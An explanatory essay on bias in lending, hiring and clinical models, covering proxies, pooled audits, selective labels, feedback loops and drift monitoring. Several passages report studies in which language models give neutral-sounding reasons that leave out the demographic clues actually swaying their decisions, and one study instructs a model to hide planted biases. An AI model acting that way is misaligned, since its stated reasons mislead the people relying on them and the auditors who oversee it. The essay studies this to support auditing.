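Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two groups, A and B, and its loan officers have always given applicants from group A one undeserved extra point. Nine out of ten applicants in group A live in the north of the city, and nine out of ten in group B live in the south. The lender trains a model to reproduce the officers' scores. If group is one of the inputs, the model gives it a weight of 1 and ignores the address, so an auditor can see the bias at once.

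Now suppose the lender leaves group out. Since 90% of northern applicants belong to group A, the model's best guess is to add 0.9 points for a northern address and 0.1 for a southern one. The average bonus is

- group A: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- group B: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The gap between the groups is 0.64 points, so the model keeps almost two-thirds of the bias without using group. An attribution that compared each applicant with the average would correctly assign zero credit to group and most of the credit to address. If three inputs each matched group 90% of the time, independently of one another, the gap would be about 0.90 points. A complicated model can combine many weak clues in this way, even if none of them looks suspicious.

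An auditor can check for proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the other inputs. This test is not enough, because income and credit history may predict group membership and also be good reasons for a decision. The auditor still has to compare how the groups fare and ask whether the task justifies any difference. Both the test and the comparison require knowing which group each person belongs to, so a lender that deletes this information to avoid discrimination can no longer check for it in these ways.

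Proxies can be hard to guess. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model receives no name, race or sex, and the company tries to remove bias from every model. Some models still recommended Black and Asian applicants much less often than others.

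Bana told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that she guessed behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race. In one game, players pop balloons to measure their tolerance for risk, and someone living at the poverty line may have learned to be more careful than someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the existing employees used as examples were not very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

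Language models can pick up similar clues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés about membership of a college's alumni technology network. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The choice of college was enough to bias the models' interview decisions.

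A college's name also conveys prestige and location, so the difference might have had nothing to do with race. Karvonen and Marks tested this by using a separate dataset to find a direction in the models' internal activity that was linked to race, then suppressing that direction. The bias shrank considerably, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, something that deleting names from résumés would not have prevented.

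### Averages over many jobs

Comparing outcomes by group would reveal most proxies, but the result depends on which outcomes the auditor combines. Under a guideline called the four-fifths rule, US regulators divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio of lower to higher rate |
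|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Second job | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Both jobs together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the test by a wide margin. The difference of 30 percentage points is also too large to be a plausible accident. If both groups really had the same 35% chance of selection, the typical random difference would be

√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.067

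or 6.7 points. The actual difference is 4.4 times as large, and the usual threshold is 1.96. But an auditor who pools the two jobs finds no difference at all.

Bommasani and colleagues had records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. When they pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths test, in line with the company's own earlier analysis. They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

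| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions that failed the test for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |

The positions that failed for Black applicants received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.87% of all applications from Black people. The positions that failed for Asian applicants received 115,317 applications from Asian people, or 14.74% of their total. Of the Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position that failed for them. Some accounts, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, give 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that is the share of applications. If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most favoured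 group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some failures by chance, so the figures in the table include a correction. Without it, 17.6% of positions failed for Black applicants. Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of the failures. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but about one position in six failed.

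Pooling probably hid the bias by diluting large gaps at some positions with small gaps at many others. Black applicants had a lower rate overall, but the ratio of 0.90 was high enough to pass. Stanford HAI explains the result differently, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. The table suggests that there was little cancelling of this kind, because very few positions failed for White applicants.

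Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on these findings, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An earlier study that pymetrics paid for examined seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a model that treats groups equally in the training data may not do so among applicants for a particular job.

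Failing the four-fifths test is grounds for an investigation but does not by itself make a model illegal. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the models picked good employees, whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well, or what employers did with the recommendations. They also treated every score below 0.5 as a rejection, while some clients used finer categories. Other vendors' products might do better or worse. Even with these limitations, the pooled audit is inadequate, because an employer fills one position at a time, and an average over 156 employers does not show what happened to the applicants for any of them. Yet official guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let auditors pool data this way.

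### Missing records and closed systems

Even the analysis by position covered only a minority of applicants, because about 60% had no race on record, and employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the problem, since they could not count affected people whose race was missing and had to leave out positions where too few applicants stated their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the failure rate could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who do not.

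Outcomes can also be missing for the people a model rejects. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 local applicants and 60 of 100 immigrants, and 95% of the borrowers in each group repay. The repayment records contain no sign that the model is worse at judging immigrants. If the 40 refused immigrants would have repaid at the same rate, the lender has turned away 38 good customers, but it will never observe these mistakes. Employers have the same problem, because they don't learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Bana advises employers to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. This requires some extra interviews, and a lender that did the same would have to accept some defaults.

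An employer that looks only at its own applicants also cannot know whether the people it rejects are being rejected everywhere else for the same reason. The pymetrics models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If rejections were independent and equally likely everywhere, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418<sup>4</sup>), but 10% were. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for differences between positions and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict, whatever the number of applications. One reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, and different employers sometimes use the same model.

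The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of the models. But when the researchers simulated people applying more widely to related positions, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

Outsiders can seldom do this kind of work. Researchers can look for patterns in a search engine by typing in queries, but they usually cannot use a hiring tool without buying it, and most vendors keep their data private. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily and agreed that it could not edit or veto the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

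### The lawsuit against Workday

Missing data are also an issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the first lawsuits to challenge the use of AI in hiring. Derek Mobley claims that recommendation software from Workday, which sells personnel systems to more than 11,500 organisations, discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 joined him. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview.

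That May 2025 order provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard the plaintiffs had to meet at that stage as a "low bar", and the court did not decide whether the software was biased. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In March 2026 the plaintiffs amended their complaint to describe possible proxies for disability, including gaps in employment and medical leave (HR Dive, 2026). In June the judge let their claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

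The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes of applicants, potentially millions of people. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse and to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday do not include it.

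If that is correct, the plaintiffs cannot yet calculate for age what Bommasani and colleagues calculated for race. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe in their statements the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, and one cannot tell from their accounts whether the features made rejection more likely for older applicants. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

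### Reasons that leave out the bias

When records are missing, an auditor can still test a language model by writing the test cases. The auditor takes a résumé or loan application, changes only the name or some other clue to the applicant's group, and gives both versions to the model. The model will usually also explain its answer, so the auditor can check whether the explanation mentions the clue.

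In early tests of this kind, which included few realistic details, an instruction not to discriminate was often enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks kept the instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' stated reasons for these decisions sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

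*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for influences on a model's decisions that the model doesn't mention. One language model reads a few sample files and suggests characteristics that might affect a decision. It then writes two versions of each file, one with the characteristic and one without, and the model under test decides on both.

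A single changed decision proves little, because language models can give different answers to the same question. The statistical test therefore compares changes in the two directions. Suppose that out of 1,000 loan files, 60 get approval only with the characteristic and 20 only without it. The net effect is 4 percentage points, and the test statistic is

(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

which is far above 3.84, the usual threshold for a single test. With 42 changes in one direction and 38 in the other, the statistic would be 0.2, and the changes would look like noise. Arcuschin and colleagues used a stricter threshold because they tested many characteristics. They counted an influence as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

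One study tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed between versions.

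Every unstated gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every unstated racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. Most were between 2 and 6 points. They also found influences that an auditor might not have thought to test. For instance, both Gemma models were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone. Whether that is unfair depends on the task, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, justified or not.

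To check the method, they secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain characteristics and to hide that it was doing so. The search caught 85% of these planted biases. It can still miss a characteristic that nobody suggests, and the rewritten files sometimes also differ in unintended ways. The hiring test used only one software engineering job, so its results may not apply to nursing or management.

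A model that mentions race isn't necessarily fairer than one that doesn't. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related characteristic in 6% of its ordinary responses, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The search counts such a remark as a mention, so it can drop the influence from its list of unstated biases even if the background did affect the decision. An auditor should compare the decisions on the paired files before treating these mentions as a sign of fairness.

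The direction of a bias can also depend on what the auditor measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different clues to sex and race. They asked five language models to estimate a salary, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%.

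Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues used the same adjectives for both on a smaller set of résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer that checked only who got an interview might conclude that a model favours women and never notice that it would offer them less money. (The two results come from different models and files, so nobody has yet shown both in the same system.)

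Telling a model to ignore a candidate's name may not remove gender bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found a preference for women that persisted when the models were told to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal activity. At each layer, they found the direction that separates, for example, inputs about Black people from inputs about White people. While the model reads a résumé, their program moves the model's activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, which leaves the model less information about race to act on. Differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1, but some models' scores on a general-knowledge test dropped by up to 3.7%. An employer that rents a model over the internet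 normally can't access its internal activity and would have to rely on the developer to make this change. The developer can remove only the directions it thinks to look for, so a preference for formal writing would remain.

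## What retraining does to an existing bias

Retraining on new data can remove a bias, leave it in place or create a new one. The result depends largely on whether the new data contain the cases the model got wrong. In lending they often don't, because a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approved them.

### A group that never gets a loan

Suppose 80% of people in each of two groups, A and B, would repay a loan. A lender estimates each group's repayment rate from past loans and approves a group only if its estimate is at least 70%. It has made hundreds of loans to group A, and its estimate of 80% is correct. It has made only ten to group B, and six of those borrowers repaid, so its estimate for B is 60%. Even with a true rate of 80%, there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer out of ten borrowers repay.

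The lender now refuses everyone in group B. A year later it retrains the model on 1,000 new loans, all to group A, of which 800 were repaid. The estimate for A is still 80%, and the estimate for B still rests on the same ten loans. Every later retraining gives the same result. The model passes an accuracy check because it predicts that 80% of approved borrowers will repay, and 80% do.

If the lender had instead overestimated how likely group B was to repay, it would have approved these applicants, seen more defaults than it expected and lowered its estimate. Retraining therefore tends to correct estimates that are too generous but preserve those that are too strict.

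Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the lender's decisions select which outcomes it sees. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two common responses in credit. One treats approved applicants as the whole population. The other, reject inference, estimates the missing outcomes. If the lender used its own model to make those estimates, it would record 60% of the refused applicants in group B as people who would have repaid. The next version would learn the same 60% from what looked like much more evidence.

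*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) calculates how much such estimates distort a comparison between groups. The error in a group's estimated repayment rate is its refusal rate multiplied by the model's average error on the people it refused. For group B, this is 1 × (60% − 80%), or −20 percentage points, so the lender would see a 20-point difference between groups that repay equally well.

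Testing a lender's fairness using only approved applicants can hide a real gap between groups. One common test compares the share of creditworthy people in each group whom the lender approves. If the lender approved every creditworthy person in group A and one in 20 in group B, these shares would be 100% and 5%. Among approved applicants, however, both shares are 100% by definition, so the test always shows a gap of zero, as Valdrighi and colleagues prove.

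### Random approvals and who pays for them

The lender could correct its estimate by approving some people in group B at random. If it made 50 such loans, about 40 borrowers would repay, and its estimate would rise to 46 out of 60, or 77%. Bad luck has about a 6% chance of keeping the estimate below 70%. Otherwise the lender would start approving the whole group and keep learning from the results.

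*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains that learning from selective labels requires some random decisions, and describes a way to correct the resulting data. A lender that approves one applicant in 20 at random counts each of those loans 20 times when it estimates results for all applicants. The estimate is noisy if it relies on a few heavily weighted loans, and weighting can't help if the lender approves nobody.

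Suppose the lender earns $3,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $7,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 70%. It estimates a rate of 60%, so it expects to lose $50,000 on the 50 random loans. At the true rate of 80% it would earn $50,000, but it can't know this beforehand, and if its estimate had been correct, it would have lost the money. The ten or so borrowers who default would be left with debts and worse credit records, while much of the benefit would go to later applicants. Without the experiment, group B is harmed, because 80 of every 100 people refused would have repaid.

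Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning algorithm that encourages this kind of exploration. In simulations based partly on real data, it was about as fair and as profitable as an algorithm given every applicant's true outcome. A real lender would also have to explain to the applicants it still refused why others had been chosen by chance.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

The lender's mistake lasts because of a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data used to train its next version. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of loop by what the decision changes, and links them to three kinds of bias. Representation bias means the data do not represent the population. Historical bias means the data are accurate, but past unfairness has made the groups different. Measurement bias means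 a recorded input or outcome is a worse stand-in for the real quantity in some groups than in others.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or stays | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles change a reader's opinions | Historical |
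| Feature | The recorded inputs | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | The result being predicted | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Measurement |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns only about people it approved | Representation |

Several feedback loops can operate at once. For example, a refusal might remove one case from the training data and also discourage other members of the group from applying.

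Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on a website that decides whether to recommend an item to each of 1,000 users and retrains its model after every round. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and a newcomer's chance of belonging to a group rose with the group's size. The group that was less interested in the item fell from 504 users to 89. In the individual loop, recommendations changed people's interests, and the two groups moved further apart. In the outcome loop, users became about 20% more or less likely to click depending on whether they got the recommendation, and the model came to treat this effect as if it were real interest or a lack of it.

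The feature loop removed a bias. The website initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but new clicks gradually corrected the records until the error disappeared. In the ML model loop, which is the lender's problem, predictions stayed poor for the less interested group long after they had become accurate for the other. The predictions eventually improved because a few members of that group had click records good enough to get a recommendation, which gave the model the evidence it lacked. In the lender's case, Group B had no such exceptions because the lender judged everyone in it by the same estimate.

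Developers seldom test remedies for bias over many rounds of retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that did so, nearly all about recommendation systems. They also cite simulations in which a remedy worked at first and failed later.

### Patrols that follow their own records

A feedback loop can exaggerate a real difference as well as preserve a false one. Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen based on records of past incidents, and officers add to those records wherever they patrol. The simplest model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) has one officer and two areas. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with a probability equal to that area's share of the recorded incidents, and records any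 crime found there.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to one area and 10% of visits to the other. Patrols in proportion to crime would be split 52% to 48%. If the records start out equal, about 52% of new incidents come from the first area, which raises its share of the records and so its share of the visits. The first area then has both more visits and more crimes per visit, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets all the visits. Equal crime rates don't reliably lead to an equal split either. If each area starts with one recorded incident, every possible long-run split is equally likely.

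With rates this close, the effect is extremely slow. In this model, the first area's records would have to grow roughly 86-fold before it got even 60% of the visits. The effect is much faster when the difference is larger and the software discards old incidents, as in a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. The busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending every patrol there. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

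The proposed remedy discards some of the records. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find in the first area and 10% of those they find in the other area. Two areas with equal crime then contribute equally to the remaining records, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Ensign and colleagues also tried this on PredPol, a commercial system. Its simulated patrols had varied widely from run to run, but with the remedy they fluctuated around the correct split.

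These results assume that police find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how many really occur. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful and that their remedy might not work if it is false. The remedy also requires at least a few visits to each area. The lender couldn't use it for group B, because there are no new records from that group to keep or discard.

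### Ten years of surgical risk scores

A model's performance can change by different amounts in different groups even when nobody acts on its output. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, call this fairness drift. They also raise the problem of feedback from successful treatment. If a warning leads doctors to prevent a complication, the records show that the patient stayed well, and a retrained model may learn that similar patients are safe.

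*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), the largest study here, avoids that problem because it built its models from past records, so no doctor had acted on the scores. It used 1,739,666 surgical cases from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Three random forests, which did not have race as an input, were trained on 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The study then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

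One copy of each model stayed unchanged, while another was updated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes. The updates were recalibrations, which adjust the scores without refitting the forest. For example, if patients with a score of 10% now have a complication 8% of the time, recalibration changes the 10% to 8%. The model for death needed two updates, the readmission model six and the pneumonia model four.

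The table shows the 2013 gaps in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of patients the model correctly classified as high or low risk. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication that the model classified as high risk. "Uncertain" marks gaps that could plausibly be zero.

| Outcome | Accuracy, Black minus White | Accuracy, women minus men | Sensitivity, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
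| Death | +2.0 | +12.5 | +8.6 (uncertain) |
| Readmission | −0.5 (uncertain) | +9.6 | −13.8 |
| Pneumonia | +1.3 | +9.0 | −17.9 |

The models were more accurate for women without necessarily working better for them. Women had fewer complications, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting low risk. Among patients who did have complications, the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of the women than of the men.

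Over the following decade, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three unchanged models. The effect of updating differed by outcome.

| Outcome | Accuracy gap between women and men, unchanged model | Same gap, updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Widened | Widened less |
| Readmission | Widened | Returned to nearly its original size |
| Pneumonia | Widened | No detectable benefit |

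(The paper's discussion credits updating with some improvement for pneumonia too, but its statistical test found no difference.)

The clearest change for Black and White patients was in the pneumonia model, where accuracy fell for both groups but further for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. In the readmission model, overall performance declined while the racial gaps stayed stable, and updating did not affect their size.

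Updating a model could also widen a gap between groups. The unchanged pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men but stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration helped men more than women and left a larger gap in later years. This larger gap is a poor reason to keep the old model, because that model became more equal only by getting worse for men.

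A single adjustment for everyone can do more harm than that. Suppose 91% of patients are men, as in this study, and the model gives everyone a risk of 10%. The true risk then falls to 8% for men but stays at 10% for women. Recalibrating on all patients lowers every score to about 8.2%. The error for men shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, but women's scores, which were correct, are now 1.8 points too low. A hospital that checked only the average would see a clear improvement. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests a method for detecting such changes, likewise warns that fairness can worsen while overall performance looks stable.

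Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. Even this dataset contained only about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, probably with fewer than 40 deaths. Recalibration does not change the forest itself, so the study does not show how full retraining would have affected the gaps.

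### Retraining on clinical data

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which models were fully retrained. The researchers used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six periods, with different patients in each period, and compared four retraining strategies. The table gives the average gap in sensitivity between groups, in percentage points, and the AUC (guessing would give 0.5).

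| Strategy | AUC | Sex | Age | Carer's education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

In every column, retraining on all past data gave smaller gaps than never retraining, but it did not remove any of them. The random sample gave better predictions than the latest period alone, though it was only about as large as one period's data, so variety in the data seems to have mattered more than quantity. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest period consistently widened disparities, but their averages do not support this for sex, where that strategy had the smallest gap.

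None of these models was very accurate, and each period in a dataset had only about 17 to 30 patients. With groups this small, chance alone would produce sizeable gaps, so small differences between strategies mean little. The same caution applies to the finding that, after repeated retraining, predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older patients and 1.3% of younger ones.

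Collecting more data from a disadvantaged group would have fixed the lender's mistake, but it does not work in every case. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care records from one hospital, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another. For one hospital, adding records from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients in the "Other" category. At another hospital, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell significantly while overall accuracy rose.

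Neither increasing a group's share of the training data nor choosing hospitals whose patients resembled those in the test reliably improved the model's accuracy for that group. Accuracy was more closely related to whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in the group. New records can upset that match if they come from a hospital where the outcome is more or less common. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining new data with recalibration, and the Veterans Affairs results suggest checking each group separately afterward.

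### Choosing the least biased version

Retraining can change a model's fairness as a side effect, but an operator can also use it deliberately to reduce bias, because equally accurate versions of a model may treat groups differently. A lender could train several versions with different random seeds, discard any that are not accurate enough, and use the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups. A lender that trains only one version is in effect choosing at random, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that a randomly chosen model may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one available.

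Critics object that a lender could search forever for a less discriminatory model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The lender first decides how large an improvement would justify the cost of training another model. After training each model, the lender calculates an upper limit, valid with high probability, on the improvement to expect from the next, and stops when that limit falls below the threshold. In tests on public credit and housing data, each model after about the 60th brought a gain of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough.

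The gains shrink as a lender trains more versions. Suppose the gap in approval rates averages 10 percentage points across seeds and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected gap would be about 6.9 points for the best of ten versions, 5.4 for the best of 60 and 5.0 for the best of 100. These are true gaps, but a lender can only measure gaps on a limited number of test cases. The version that looks best will do so partly by luck, so the lender should check it on fresh records.

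The search can reduce only biases that differ between versions. If the lender trained 60 versions on its original records, all of them would learn that six out of ten borrowers in group B repay. The accuracy requirement would not help either, because the lender can measure accuracy only on people it approved. Likewise, a hospital that predicts costs instead of medical need would have the wrong target whichever seed it chose.

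The improvement may also disappear at the next update. If the lender picks the best of 60 versions this year and trains only one next year, it should expect the gap to return to about 10 points.

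## What operators and the law can require at each update

A lender has to check its explanations after every retraining, just as it has to check for bias. It can monitor the model between updates for signs that conditions have changed, and at each update it can save what it would need to explain past decisions. The law already requires some of this, though less than one might expect.

### Monitoring attributions instead of outcomes

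Because loan outcomes arrive so late, a fall in accuracy is a slow warning. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, propose monitoring the model's attributions, which are available at once. (Two of them worked at Schufa, a German credit bureau.)

The lender first calculates attributions for people from the training period whose records it kept out of training. It then uses the same model to calculate attributions for new applicants. Finally, it trains a simple classifier to predict, from the attributions alone, which group a person belongs to. If the classifier does no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5, the lender has found no change in how the model uses its inputs. A higher AUC indicates an explanation shift, and the classifier's weights show which inputs are responsible.

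Suppose version 1 of the toy loan model, 2 × income + history, stays in use while the average applicant's income falls from 5 to 4 and the average history rises from 4 to 6. The average score is still 14, so a lender that tracked only the average score would miss the change. But the average attributions, measured against the original averages, are now −2 for income and +2 for history. The lender has to keep the original averages as its baseline, because updating them would return both average attributions to zero and hide the shift.

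The lender could monitor the inputs directly, but many changes in inputs don't matter, as Dasari found with card transactions. An input that the model ignores always has a SHAP value of zero, so drift in that input doesn't set off a monitor that tracks SHAP values. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where they clearly shifted the distribution of an input unrelated to the outcome and the attributions didn't change.

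Attributions can also reveal a change in how inputs are correlated. In another simulation, the correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2 while each input's own distribution stayed the same. Tests on one input at a time detected no difference, even with 50,000 cases. The same tests on SHAP values detected a clear difference, because the model multiplied the two inputs.

In a test on real data, the researchers trained a model on Californians' 2014 records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to 2018 records. The attributions changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the change was mainly due to place of birth.

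When the researchers mixed in people from an ethnic group absent from the training data, the monitor's signal rose almost perfectly in line with the group's share (a correlation of 0.98), but a simpler, standard comparison of the inputs did just as well (0.99). The size of the signal also depends on which model and classifier are paired. On one income dataset, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across pairings, so a lender can't interpret an AUC of 0.58 until it knows what is normal for its own pair.

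### What a quiet monitor can miss

This monitor cannot detect concept drift, the case in which an operator most needs to retrain. A fixed model gives the same kinds of applicants the same scores and attributions even if more of them start to default. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy.

Once the lender has outcomes and has fitted a new version, it can detect such a change by comparing the two versions' attributions for the same people, allowing for the differences that a new random seed alone would cause. In a simulation of such a change, the true rule changed from x₁² × x₂ to x₁ × x₂². The distributions of the inputs, the outcomes and the two models' predictions stayed the same, and only the SHAP values differed.

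A monitor can also be too crude to detect a change in the data. Many operators only check whether the most important inputs are still the same. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested this by training two kinds of tree-based model on several datasets, adding noise to the test records and comparing the SHAP rankings before and after. On COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records, one type of noise left the ten most important inputs in the same order for both models, but a separate drift detector, trained to distinguish the old records from the new ones, raised an alarm.

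The rankings sometimes changed. Under a harsher type of noise on a dataset of crime in US communities, only one of the top three inputs stayed in the top three, and the AUC fell from about 0.90 to 0.81. In the one test with a natural change, the researchers trained two models on US consumer spending from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 2020, the first year of the pandemic. One model kept its top five inputs in order, while the other kept the same top three but reordered them.

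Stable rankings are not necessarily a fault in SHAP. The model had not changed, so its explanation should change only if the features contributed differently to its predictions on the new records. Rankings also discard most of the information in the attributions. In one of Mougan and colleagues' simulations, a comparison of rankings had a correlation of 0.52 with the true size of the shift, while their method, which uses the full distribution of attributions, reached 0.99.

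The most worrying result in Zafar and colleagues' tests concerns bias. They changed the age and race inputs in COMPAS and looked at false positives, people the model wrongly classed as likely to reoffend.

| Group | False positives before | False positives after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Privileged | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

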